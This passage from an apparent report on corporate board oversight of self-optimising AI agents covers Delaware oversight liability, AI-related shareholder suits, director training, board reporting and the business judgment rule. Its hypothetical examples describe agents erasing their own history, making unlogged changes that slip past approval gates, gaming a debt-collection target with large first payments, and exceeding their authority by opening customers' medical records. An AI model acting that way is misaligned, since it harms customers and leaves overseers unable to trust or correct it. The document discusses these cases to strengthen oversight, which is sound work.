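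There are good reasons for this. Judges see a decision after it has gone wrong, when the warning that mattered is easy to pick out from hundreds that didn't. Shareholders who don't want business risk can buy government bonds instead. If every risk in a board paper could later support a lawsuit, directors would have an incentive to ask for fewer papers. They might also refuse useful technology, such as a routing agent that could prevent crashes by shortening journeys and so putting fewer tired drivers on the road.

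The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* goes further and argues that the ruling reduces directors' exposure. The reduction may be greatest at companies with thorough paperwork. Boeing's directors had a specialist committee, frequent reports and a discussion of safety at every meeting, but a panel still came off an aircraft. The legal standard depends on whether directors tried, so meeting it is little evidence that passengers, or a haulier's drivers, are safe.

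A company's public statements can also lead to litigation. A federal suit over what Boeing told investors about the door plug incident was still pending after the Delaware dismissal, although the plaintiffs had suffered a setback on appeal. If the haulier had announced that people approved every change to its agent, its directors might win the oversight case and still have to defend that statement.

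### Where the courts stand

In May 2026 three lawyers at WilmerHale wrote that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026), and none appears to have done so by December. They also warned that AI systems are often black boxes, which makes it hard to find the cause of an incident. The cause is even harder to find when an agent erases its own history.

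Shareholders have meanwhile begun to sue directors over how companies obtain AI training data. The newest known suit, filed in a federal court in California, targets Alphabet, Google's parent. Eslinger (2026) reported on 12 November that the plaintiff accuses the board of ignoring red flags that Alphabet was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The allegations are unproven, and the suit concerns training data, not whether the models changed themselves or escaped control.

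The suit follows a pattern. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026) counted five earlier ones by August, against leaders of Nvidia, Microsoft, Adobe and Apple:

- The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) against Adobe's leaders refers to a "tidal wave of litigation", a phrase that also appears in the Alphabet suit. It argues that copyright suits against other AI developers were "blazing red flags" for Adobe.
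- Microsoft's leaders face a claim that they breached their duties by investing in OpenAI and supplying it with computing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers* (2026).
- The *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that Apple extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without the written consent that Illinois law requires.

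These plaintiffs have avoided the SolarWinds problem by alleging that the companies broke copyright or privacy law. They may still struggle to show bad faith, because a lawsuit against another company doesn't prove that the directors' own company is breaking the law, and directors who honestly believed the training was lawful have a defence. A ruling in any of these cases might show how judges treat red flags about AI, but it would not settle whether a board must monitor a system that rewrites itself. A federal court's view of Delaware law also does not bind Delaware courts.

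Directors are easier to hold liable in Britain and Australia than in Delaware, because carelessness can be enough. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and expects more of a director with special expertise. British companies generally cannot excuse directors in advance from liability for negligence, although Delaware companies can. Australia's Corporations Act sets a similar standard of care, with some protection for informed business judgements, and the Australian regulator can ask a court to fine or disqualify directors. In the Centro case of 2011, an Australian court found that directors had breached their duty by approving accounts that wrongly classed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They could not rely entirely on managers and auditors to have read the accounts properly. In either country,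 the haulier's directors might have to explain why they never asked what the agent could change, even if they had acted in good faith. But British shareholders need a court's permission to bring a derivative claim, so the stricter duty does not necessarily lead to more lawsuits.

### A governance pack for the board

The Stanford post recommends that directors tell management to produce a single "governance pack" on any self-improving system and update it on a schedule the board sets. The pack would summarise the system's architecture, its logs, its approval gates, its plans for incidents and its position under California's law. For the haulier, one quarter's pack might contain:

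| Part of the pack | The haulier's entry |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The agent can rewrite its scheduling code, but not the driving limit, the logs or the tests |
| Logs | 84 rewrites, all logged. Internal audit traced 19 of 20 schedules back to the code that produced them |
| Approval gates | Engineers reviewed 11 rewrites and rejected two |
| Incident plans | Staff last rehearsed the switch to fixed routes in June, and it took 50 minutes |
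| Legal position | California's law does not apply. Three schedules broke the driving limit |

The post lists what the pack should cover but not what directors should do with it. In this example, the board needs to respond to both the 20th schedule and the three illegal ones. If the minutes again read "Noted", the pack becomes the shareholders' best evidence. The board could instead suspend unreviewed rewrites, give the technology officer two weeks to find the cause, and put her answer on the next agenda. A record of these steps in the minutes would probably defeat a bad-faith claim even if her first repair failed, and the steps themselves might prevent the crash.

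The board that nobody told had the better defence because of its safety committee, so its example doesn't show that directors are safer without a board pack. Boeing's directors won with years of detailed reports in the record.

The pack also needs a check that starts with what happened on the road. Boeing's workers had made no record of removing the bolts, so a report compiled from the factory's records could not have shown that they were missing. If the haulier's agent makes a change without logging it, a count of logged changes will omit it but still look complete. Internal audit should therefore begin with the schedules drivers received, compare them with the hours recorded in the cabs, and work back to the code. Boeing tested its inspectors by having staff deliberately leave debris on aircraft to see whether anyone found it. The haulier could similarly plant an illegal 12-hour schedule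 in a test copy of the system each month and report to the board whether the checks caught it.

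## How directors gain the technical understanding they need

A governance pack helps only directors who can tell which entries should worry them. An entry such as "84 rewrites, all logged" should not reassure them unless they know what the rewrites changed. Most directors will never read the code, so they have to learn enough to question the people who do.

### What surveys of directors show

Many directors think their boards know too little about AI. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that 71% of directors call AI the board capability most in need of strengthening. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, took the figure from its own annual survey of directors, which it had not yet published. The figure measures directors' worry rather than their knowledge, and a board that has begun asking hard questions may worry more than one that has never asked any.

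Sandlin and colleagues report that in NACD's 2025 survey of public company boards, which had 211 responses, more than 62% of boards had set aside meeting time for AI. Only 23% had assessed how AI might disrupt their company's strategy, and about 11% had approved a yearly budget for AI projects.

The *Global Board Governance Survey*, run by the consultancy Protiviti with BoardProspects, covered 772 board members and senior executives worldwide. It found that 26% of boards discuss AI at every meeting, according to TechIntelPro's *Only 26% of Boards Discuss AI Every Meeting*. Companies that reported high returns from AI were far more likely to do so. The discussions may not have produced the returns, because a company making money from AI also has more to discuss.

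PwC, NACD and Protiviti sell advice or training to boards, so they benefit when boards lack expertise. The gap NACD reports between what boards discuss and what they do is still believable, because directors had little reason to make their own boards look worse than they were.

PwC, using data from the research firm ESGAUGE, reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2021. But the accounting firm EY counted only 12% in 2022, according to Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. The two firms probably define the committee differently. Titles are little help because they vary so much. Woerner and her colleagues found more than 475 among 3,711 board committees. The charter, which sets out a committee's duties, is more useful. A director can check whether it specifies who approves a new objective for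 the company's AI system, or a higher limit on what the system may do.

### Whether expert boards do better

For the MIT briefing, researchers took 2,788 listed US companies with revenue above $1 billion and searched the biographies of their 28,779 directors for 162 words linked to newer technologies. They called a board "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified, and 26% of boards did. Those companies' average return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) was 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies' was 3.8 points below it.

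These two results amount to one finding, a gap of 14.7 points between the groups. Both groups are measured against an average that they largely make up, so the gains and losses have to roughly cancel out (26% of 10.9 and 74% of 3.8 are both about 2.8).

The gap is only a correlation, and higher profits may have helped companies attract the experts. Companies with savvy boards were also much larger, with an average market value $15.5 billion above their industry's, and large, successful companies find it easier to recruit sought-after directors. To show that experts raise profits, researchers would need to follow similar companies before and after some of them appointed experts.

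The history of the measure is another reason for caution. In 2019 the MIT team used 275 keywords, found that 24% of boards qualified, and reported that their companies did about 30% better on several measures. When it used the same keywords in 2024, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance had disappeared. Woerner concludes that the older skills had become standard. Directors may also have learned which words to put in their biographies, which would make the keywords a poor proxy for expertise. The team then chose new keywords and the link returned, but a measure chosen after the old one failed needs testing on fresh data.

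Return on equity also doesn't measure whether a board would notice an agent exceeding its authority. CFI.co's *Boards and AI* (2026), which repeats the MIT figures, calls them "adjacent evidence rather than direct proof", but even that seems to overstate their relevance to oversight.

In 2019, companies with one or two digitally savvy directors did no better than companies with none. A board chair told the researchers that when his board had two, "they talked mostly to each other", but that with three, digital matters came up in every conversation. A lone expert may make oversight worse if the other directors stop asking questions.

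### Six ways to learn

A director with AI expertise can challenge a weak answer on the spot. But a board of eight can't give three seats to AI specialists without losing people who understand the company's accounts, customers or industry. AI expertise also goes out of date quickly. Someone who built credit models in 2019, for example, may never have supervised an AI agent.

A technology committee gives directors more time to discuss technology. One director told the MIT team that before his company had one, strategic technology questions took up perhaps 10% of the audit committee's time and 20% of the board's. Afterwards, the board spent 40% of its time on technology strategy, and the new committee spent 80% of its meetings on strategic issues. These figures are one person's estimate, and the extra time went to strategy and growth. If the committee is also meant to monitor a self-optimising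 system, its charter has to include that duty, and its independence matters as much as it does under the White House Accord.

Outside advisers suit a board that needs help a few times a year. Sandlin and colleagues describe an insurer whose directors heard from the company's own lawyers and outside specialists about lawsuits over data leaks and biased AI. The board should choose and pay these advisers itself, as with an outside auditor.

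Directors can start their training by using AI tools themselves. PwC suggests certificates, outside courses and the AI training that the company gives its employees. One board in Sandlin and colleagues' guide watched demonstrations of three systems, one each from its own company, a competitor and a neighbouring industry, and then planned full-day workshops. Demonstrations are limited because the presenter picks an example that works.

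Directors can avoid this problem by talking directly to engineers and outside evaluators. A director at OpenAI who regularly asked testing staff what had surprised them might have heard about the agents' message board in May. Directors should only ask questions on these visits, because giving instructions would create a second chain of command. Managers should stay out of the room so that the visit doesn't become another presentation.

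The sixth way is to watch a system fail. Sandlin and colleagues describe compulsory training in which directors responded to a simulated lawsuit over AI discrimination. The exercise exposed gaps in the company's procedures. A company with a self-optimising system can go further. Suppose an electricity supplier has an agent that agrees payment plans with customers who are behind on their bills. The agent learns from past cases, and its objective is to maximise the share of overdue money collected within 60 days.

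In one exercise, engineers copy an AI agent, remove its check on whether a customer can afford the plan, and run the copy through a year of old cases. The directors receive the usual board report for each simulated quarter and vote on whether to let the agent continue. Afterwards, the engineers show them when the harm began. If it began in the first quarter and the board didn't vote to stop the agent until the fourth, either the report or the way the directors read it has to change.

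Nobody seems to have tested these six routes against each other. For most companies, the exercise and the visits are the place to start, because they are cheap and teach directors about the company's own system. A company whose whole business depends on such a system also needs expert directors.

### Directors who use AI themselves

Directors are also starting to use AI in their own work. Researchers interviewed more than 50 chairs and other senior directors between June and September 2024 and found that very few had made AI part of their board work, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*. In PwC's latest survey, 40% of directors used AI for oversight, up from 35% a year earlier.

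Directors get selective information from the executives they oversee, often just before a meeting. INSEAD Knowledge's *A Revolution in Governance*, which also advertises INSEAD's course on AI for boards, predicts that AI will let directors match executives' understanding of the business. The argument holds for a 300-page board pack that nobody has time to read, but a program that summarises management's papers can't report what management left out of them.

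An experiment at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton compared human boards with an artificial one. For *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025) gave six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents the same business case and agenda. The agents discussed it among themselves, following normal board procedure and using a shared system of memory. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes the scoring. Each board held a two-hour meeting, which the researchers transcribed. The human boards assessed themselves, and independent experts and AI assessors judged all seven boards under eight headings:

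- decision quality
- how practical the decisions were
- collective learning
- directors' participation
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better than the human directors on almost everything. Assessors wrote that the human directors "hesitated and circled around options" and showed little sign of having read the papers closely. The AI agents quoted figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them and turned decisions into specific actions. The agents were weaker on the informal and personal side of governance, such as building trust.

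The result is embarrassing for directors, but it has limits. There was only one AI board, and the case was an exercise, so nobody could see whether its decisions would have worked. Boards could do well under several of the headings by talking clearly and in an orderly way, which language models are good at, and AI assessors may favour prose that resembles their own. Most importantly for oversight, every board received the same papers, so the experiment couldn't test whether a board would discover something the papers left out.

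The researchers don't recommend replacing directors. Stanislav Shekshnia told Stern that AI could summarise papers, suggest alternatives when management offers only one option, coach directors during meetings, or even take part as a quasi-member. Kazakhstan's national wealth fund has gone further by appointing an AI system called SKAI as a voting director.

Each use has a drawback. Megan Pantelides of the consultancy Board Intelligence warned Stern that recordings of every remark could end up in a lawsuit. *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’* (Shein, 2025) reports a concern from *Harvard Business Review* interviews about chairs who let AI draft their agendas. The agenda determines what the board will not discuss, so drafting it is a poor task to automate.

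### When the chief executive has a private adviser

Executives can also use AI, which may change what they tell the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who finds a deal she cannot judge. She can ask the board, which gives good advice but learns that she needed help and may replace her. Or she can ask an AI adviser, which is less reliable but lets her keep her need for help private.

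In one of their examples, a successful deal is worth $1 million. She earns a $40,000 bonus if the deal succeeds and values keeping her job at $48,000. The board would judge the deal correctly 60% of the time and has a 50% chance of being independent enough to dismiss her for asking.

- If she asks, she can expect 60% of $40,000 plus 50% of $48,000, or $48,000.
- If she keeps quiet and has no AI, she gets no bonus but keeps her job, which is also worth $48,000. She is therefore just willing to ask.
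- If she keeps quiet and consults an AI adviser that is right 20% of the time, she can expect 20% of $40,000 plus $48,000, or $56,000. She now prefers to say nothing.

To get her to speak, shareholders have to choose a friendlier board. The highest chance of dismissal at which she will still ask is:

π = (b − κ) × w / B

Here b is the board's chance of getting the deal right, κ is the AI adviser's, w is the bonus and B is what the job is worth to her. Without AI, π is 0.6 × 40,000 / 48,000, or 50%. With AI, the company can cut the bonus to about $33,300 because her job is safer, and π falls to about 28%. She again tells the board about the deal and never uses the AI adviser. But its availability leads the board to keep weak chief executives more often, which leaves the company worse off.

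AI that makes her better at judging deals herself also leads to a friendlier board, though in that case the company gains overall. Giving the board AI as well helps only partly. If AI added ten percentage points to the success rates of both the board and the private adviser, π would still drop from 50% to about 45% under the paper's formulas, because the bonus falls.

Ferreira and Li's result is theoretical, and they don't test it on real boards. It also depends on a cap on severance pay. If companies could promise a dismissed chief executive any amount, she would have less to fear from asking. But Ferreira and Li do cite some evidence for the behaviour behind the result. In experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, people who could see an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They were right less often and felt more confident.

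Ferreira and Li assume in their model that the board gives better advice than the AI does. If it doesn't, the chief executive has no reason to consult the board. Many boards may already be in that position on questions about a self-optimising system. Chief executives have more reason to tell directors about the system's problems if those directors understand it, which is a better argument for expertise than figures for return on equity.

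### What directors may rely on

Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on an informed basis. In *AI & the Business Judgment Rule*, Helleringer and Möslein (2025) argue that AI will change what "informed" means, including how much and what kind of information directors must gather. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that managers must exhaust all available sources of information, and KPMG Law's *Business judgement rule in the use of AI* suggests that this could sometimes oblige them to use AI.

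At the electricity supplier, for example, no director could read 30,000 complaints, but software could group them by subject in an hour. If 900 of them described payment plans that customers could never have afforded, directors who had the software but did not use it might struggle to claim they were informed.

In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) worry about boards relying too heavily on AI. Courts defer to directors because the directors made the decision. If an opaque system has selected the facts and narrowed the options, a board that approves the only option left has exercised little judgement, and deference would protect "not discretion, but abdication". In Board Agenda's *Directors should be liable for AI boardroom use* (2026), they propose protecting only directors who question such tools, insist on being able to trace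 the results and record why they relied on them. They also recognise that record-keeping can become a ritual in which directors sign a form without thinking.

The two arguments are compatible because Helleringer and Möslein address what directors should look at, while Montagnani and Passador address who decides. A director can use an AI summary to find the relevant pages, then read the original documents for anything she will vote on.

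Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law gives directors extra protection when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers advice from any other person if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

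A director can't treat a chatbot's answer as expert advice she was entitled to rely on. Software is not legally an officer, an employee, a committee or a person, and it is not held to professional standards. The company also hasn't selected an expert with care when a director types a question into an app the night before a meeting. Asking the question doesn't in itself make the director liable, since she can still invoke the business judgment rule.

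However, AI output can reach the board in a form that directors may rely on. If the supplier's finance director uses AI to draft a forecast, checks it and presents it as her own report, the directors are relying on her. But if they know she pasted it in unread, they will find it harder to claim good faith. They should therefore ask which parts of a report were produced by software and who checked them.

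The nearest Delaware ruling concerns the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games company, who wanted to avoid a $250 million payment to a studio the company had bought. A senior colleague warned him that firing the studio's founders wouldn't cancel the payment and would invite a lawsuit. According to Thomson Reuters' *AI executive advisor*, he then turned to ChatGPT and followed the detailed plan it gave him. The court ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's head and wrote that executives must exercise "independent human judgment". The dispute was over the payment, so the case doesn't settle how section 141(e) applies to AI, but it does show how bad it looks to follow a chatbot's advice over an expert's objection.

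Other countries reach a similar position in different ways. English law requires each director to exercise independent judgement, as Mondaq explains. *The Board Monitoring Function* (Kourabas and Tsang, 2025) finds that under Australian law directors remain responsible for the board's decisions even if AI eases their shortage of time and information. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) examines whether AI changes the doctrine radically or is just another tool. In either case, the law expects directors to take responsibility for their decisions.

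### A one-page report

A board can test its understanding on a single page. The electricity supplier's report on its payment-plan agent might look like this:

| Line | At approval | This quarter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overdue money collected within 60 days (the objective) | 64% | 71% | |
| 2. Payment plans that customers broke | 15% | 23% | 25% |
| 3. Decisions the agent got wrong, before staff corrected them | 4% | 6.5% | 7% |
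| 4. Changes to the agent | | 46, one outside the approved plan | None outside the plan |
| 5. Times the agent exceeded its authority | | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Time to switch it off in a rehearsal | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 7. Who checked the figures | Internal audit | Internal audit, except line 2 | |
| 8. Decision for the board | | Let the agent agree plans of up to $3,000, instead of $2,000 | |

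Line 1 is the number the agent tries to increase, and by itself it suggests a success.

Line 2 is closer to what the company wants, which is customers who get out of debt. It is still within its limit, so it hasn't triggered an alarm. But the agent may have learned to demand large first payments, which would explain both the increase in early money and the increase in broken plans. A customer who owes $600 might pay $300 at once and then default. Over 60 days, she counts as a better result than a customer who clears the same debt by paying $50 a month for a year.

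Line 3 counts errors before correction because, as with the furniture retailer's refunds, hard-working reviewers can hide an agent's decline.

Directors will learn little from the 46 changes on line 4, since most will be trivial. They need to know about the one change that fell outside the plan, including how it got past the approval gate.

Line 5 should include a sentence as well as a number. For example, the agent may have opened customers' medical records, which another department keeps so that it doesn't disconnect people who depend on electrical equipment. The report should include this and the date when the risk committee's chair found out.

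Line 6 has to come from a real rehearsal. An estimate would only repeat what engineers believe.

Line 7 shows that nobody independent has checked the figure that casts doubt on the good news. It should also confirm that the agent didn't compile the report.

On line 8, management asks to give the agent more authority while every result on lines 2 to 5 has worsened or broken a limit. A director doesn't need engineering knowledge to vote against that request, at least until someone has explained those results.

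The page can't answer everything, so directors also have to ask about it. These three questions need no technical knowledge:

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent were gaming its target, what would we see? | "More money early and more broken plans, which is what we do see. Staff are reading 200 of the broken plans and will report on the 14th." | "It can't game anything. It only does what we trained it to do." |
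| What can it do now that it couldn't do when we approved it? | "It can split a first payment over two weeks. It wrote that tool in August, the tool passed its tests, and the head of collections systems approved it." | "It's learning all the time, so that's hard to list." |
| When did somebody last switch it off, and what went wrong? | "On 3 September. The phone line kept offering the agent's plans for two minutes after the website had stopped. We've fixed that and will test it again next month." | "We can switch it off whenever we like." |

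Each good answer contains a date, a number or a responsible person that a director can check, and two of them include an admission that something is wrong. The bad answers give a director nothing to check, though they may all be true. An agent that games its target is doing what its training rewarded, and the off switch may work perfectly.

A manager can learn to give answers that sound good, so after each meeting the committee's chair should pick one answer and ask internal audit to verify it. To verify the second answer, an auditor would find the tool in the log, read its test results and ask the head of collections systems whether she remembers approving it.
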